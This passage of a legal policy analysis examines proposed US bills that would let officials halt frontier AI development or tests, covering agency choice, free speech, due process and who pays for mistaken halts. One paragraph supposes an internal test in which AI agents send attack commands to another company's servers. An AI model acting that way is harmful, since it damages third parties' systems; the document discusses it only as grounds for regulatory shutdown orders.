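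Another disadvantage of Commerce is that its job includes promoting American business. A Secretary might hesitate to stop a leading exporter, or be too willing to stop one the administration disliked.

A specialized agency would have a clearer purpose. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models for approving AI development and release. But a new agency could take years to hire enough experts, and the paper warns that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

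Having a court decide first would best protect labs against political misuse. But it would change little when an employee warns of dangerous testing, because a judge cannot investigate and the employee rarely has the logs. An agency with a right to the evidence is better placed to order a short halt, provided that a judge can review the order within days. Neither bill guarantees such a quick review. The Kill Switch Act allows an early appeal but sets the court no deadline, and the FRONTIER Act postpones most judicial review for weeks.

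### Free speech

A lab might claim that a shutdown order violated the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens. Mark and Scher, who work at organizations concerned with AI risk, examine how this rule would apply to government approval of new models and to secrecy for dangerous AI research.

They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption software. A federal court held in 1996 that source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but left open whether the same was true of code that only computers can read. The panel's decision is no longer binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear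 the case and the government then relaxed its rules. Model weights are much closer to code that only computers can read, since even experts cannot read them as they would an article.

Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model. They think an approval system could still survive a First Amendment challenge if it had adequate procedural safeguards. A secrecy order against research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

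Londoño objects to AI licensing because people use these models to create expressive content, and that objection is the obvious reply to the first conclusion. It is strongest against an order to close a service like ChatGPT, which millions of people use to write and find information. It applies less to an internal test, which has no public users. Sending attack commands to another company's servers is not part of public debate, and researchers ordered to stop their agents from doing so could still discuss what they had learned. The order would be more vulnerable to the objection if it also prohibited publishing the test's results.

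The FRONTIER Act could conflict with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required prompt review by a judge when officials restrain speech in advance. A 45-day order that no judge may review would not meet this requirement if it restricted protected speech. The bill preserves claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly allow a claim that a particular order is. Courts might read the exception broadly enough to cover such claims, but Congress could easily make the wording clearer.

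### Delegation and due process

Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorize a power this important. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies will therefore need new legislation before they can control AI development, and the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling has, if anything, strengthened their argument. The FRONTIER Act is clear enough because it names development and internal use. The Kill Switch Act is less clear about tests, so a lab could use the doctrine to challenge a broad reading of it.

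Congress must also give officials an "intelligible principle" to guide their decisions. The Supreme Court last struck down a law for lacking one in 1935, and both bills contain far more guidance than many laws the Court has upheld.

Due process usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government stops its business, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous surface mining immediately. Mine operators could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Kill Switch Act also sets a five-day deadline for reconsidering an order, but the Secretary can refuse by not responding. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days are harder to justify if the halt is costly and the evidence is a few hours of logs.

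Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of an approval system negligible, but advise lawmakers to define what entitlement a lab has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. This is also good advice for emergency orders, because a lab that already had permission for a test would have a stronger claim to a prompt hearing than one that had never needed permission.

### Who should pay for a mistaken halt

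Some shutdown orders will be wrong. Perez notes that even an escalator's stop button can injure riders if pressed without cause. Shutting down a commercial model can harm businesses that rely on it, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that they may need a backup system ready. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider this problem when writing its rules. An internal test has no customers, so a mistaken halt would mostly idle the lab's computers, waste time and perhaps spoil an experiment.

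Under present law the lab would probably bear these costs. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a temporary restriction is often not a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment. A lab ordered to halt for a few days to prevent harm to others would have an even weaker claim. It could not easily sue for negligence either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over officials' discretionary decisions. Neither House bill provides compensation.

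The lab could reasonably bear the cost of a short halt, because it chose to run a hazardous test and has the logs that could show the order was mistaken. If the government had to pay for every false alarm, officials might wait for certainty, as U.S. aviation regulators nearly did with the 737 MAX. But if mistakes cost the government nothing, officials have less reason to lift an order quickly, and a hostile administration could use repeated halts to punish a company.

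A fair compromise would have the lab bear the cost of the first few days of a shutdown. The government would pay for any delay after the lab met the conditions for restarting, and for orders that officials issued in bad faith. Fees from all large developers could fund these payments, so that one lab would not bear the whole cost of a precaution that protects everyone.

The FRONTIER Act protects auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophes they fail to prevent, but it does not clearly protect them from lawsuits over false alarms. An auditor might therefore face less legal risk for missing a danger than for reporting one that turned out to be harmless. The duty to refer imminent dangers would help an auditor defend itself if the lab sued, but Congress should expressly protect referrals made in good faith.
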